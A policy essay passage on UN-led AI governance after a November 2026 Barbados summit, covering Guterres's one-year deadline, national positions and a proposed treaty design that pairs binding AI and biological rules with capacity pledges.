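The UN made its own proposal while governments were still arguing about the climate pact that had failed in Antalya. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera report, quotes the full sentence, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) also reports the deadline.

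Guterres made a weaker request the same day. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story, quotes him as asking governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could do in one meeting. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen, will have to pursue the deadline for nearly all of the year. NYU CIC had expected its own, broader list of outcomes to take several years.

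Like the hybrid, the proposed framework combines shared safety measures and independent evaluation of advanced models with help for countries that can't afford to apply them. It covers only AI, although Guterres told the Security Council the next day that AI can increase risks in the life sciences. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks.

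The responses were most favorable to the parts that resemble pledges. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also asked, in much less detail, for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

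Two leaders wanted firmer conditions based on trade. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that any country buying access to a model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed it, twice as many as on the Dutch list two weeks earlier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but wanted AI to spread more quickly in developing countries.

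China's ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed the Security Council the day after the summit. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned against "erecting technological barriers". The article doesn't mention the one-year deadline. China can support a UN framework in the terms Fu used without accepting inspectors.

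Two months earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had set out the US position to the UN Security Council, saying that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). At the same meeting, Russia's representative argued that each state should decide on its own controls (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Britain was more receptive and plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

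Interest in the subject is growing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. But three of the Security Council's five permanent members have reservations about outside control of AI, and two of them build most of the leading models.

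### Whether states would accept more than pledges

One objection to this hybrid is that governments might accept the pledges and refuse the binding rules, and for AI in 2026 the objection is probably correct. In Paris, governments weakened a duty on emissions by changing one verb. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that around 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons in Geneva, in the week before the Barbados summit. The Geneva talks run by consensus, so a few military powers can stop a large majority from starting negotiations.

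It is weaker for biology, where nearly every state has already accepted a binding ban on weapons. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system for verification. The speech hasn't achieved much, but it suggests that an American government hostile to global rules on AI might accept some on engineered viruses. A year later Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council to agree that nobody should let AI build biological weapons, so at least one leading developer would support a rule covering both fields.

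Negotiators could therefore put the two rules on viruses and DNA into the convention, and the two on AI models into a protocol that takes effect only when both the United States and China have ratified it. Neither country would then have to restrain its companies before its rival did. The Paris Agreement's emissions threshold for taking effect worked similarly. Either country could block the AI protocol indefinitely, but a protocol on frontier AI would do little without both of them anyway.

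The pledges could also help win acceptance for the binding rules if the money, chips and medicines went only to countries that followed those rules. This would work best with countries that want help and might otherwise host careless laboratories. It would have almost no effect on the United States or China, which would be supplying the help. Poorer countries could reasonably object that they were accepting inspections while the richest AI powers accepted none, much as India objected to the nuclear treaty. Applying the laboratory rules to American and Chinese sites from the first day would partly answer that objection.

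Even if states accepted only the pledges, more countries would have trained regulators, and a shared channel for reporting accidents could later supply the evidence for a binding rule. But governments might point to their pledges as proof that they had dealt with the dangers. To make that harder, the treaty should state which dangerous activities it leaves without a common rule, and the COP should have to vote at every meeting on whether to add one and publish each country's vote.
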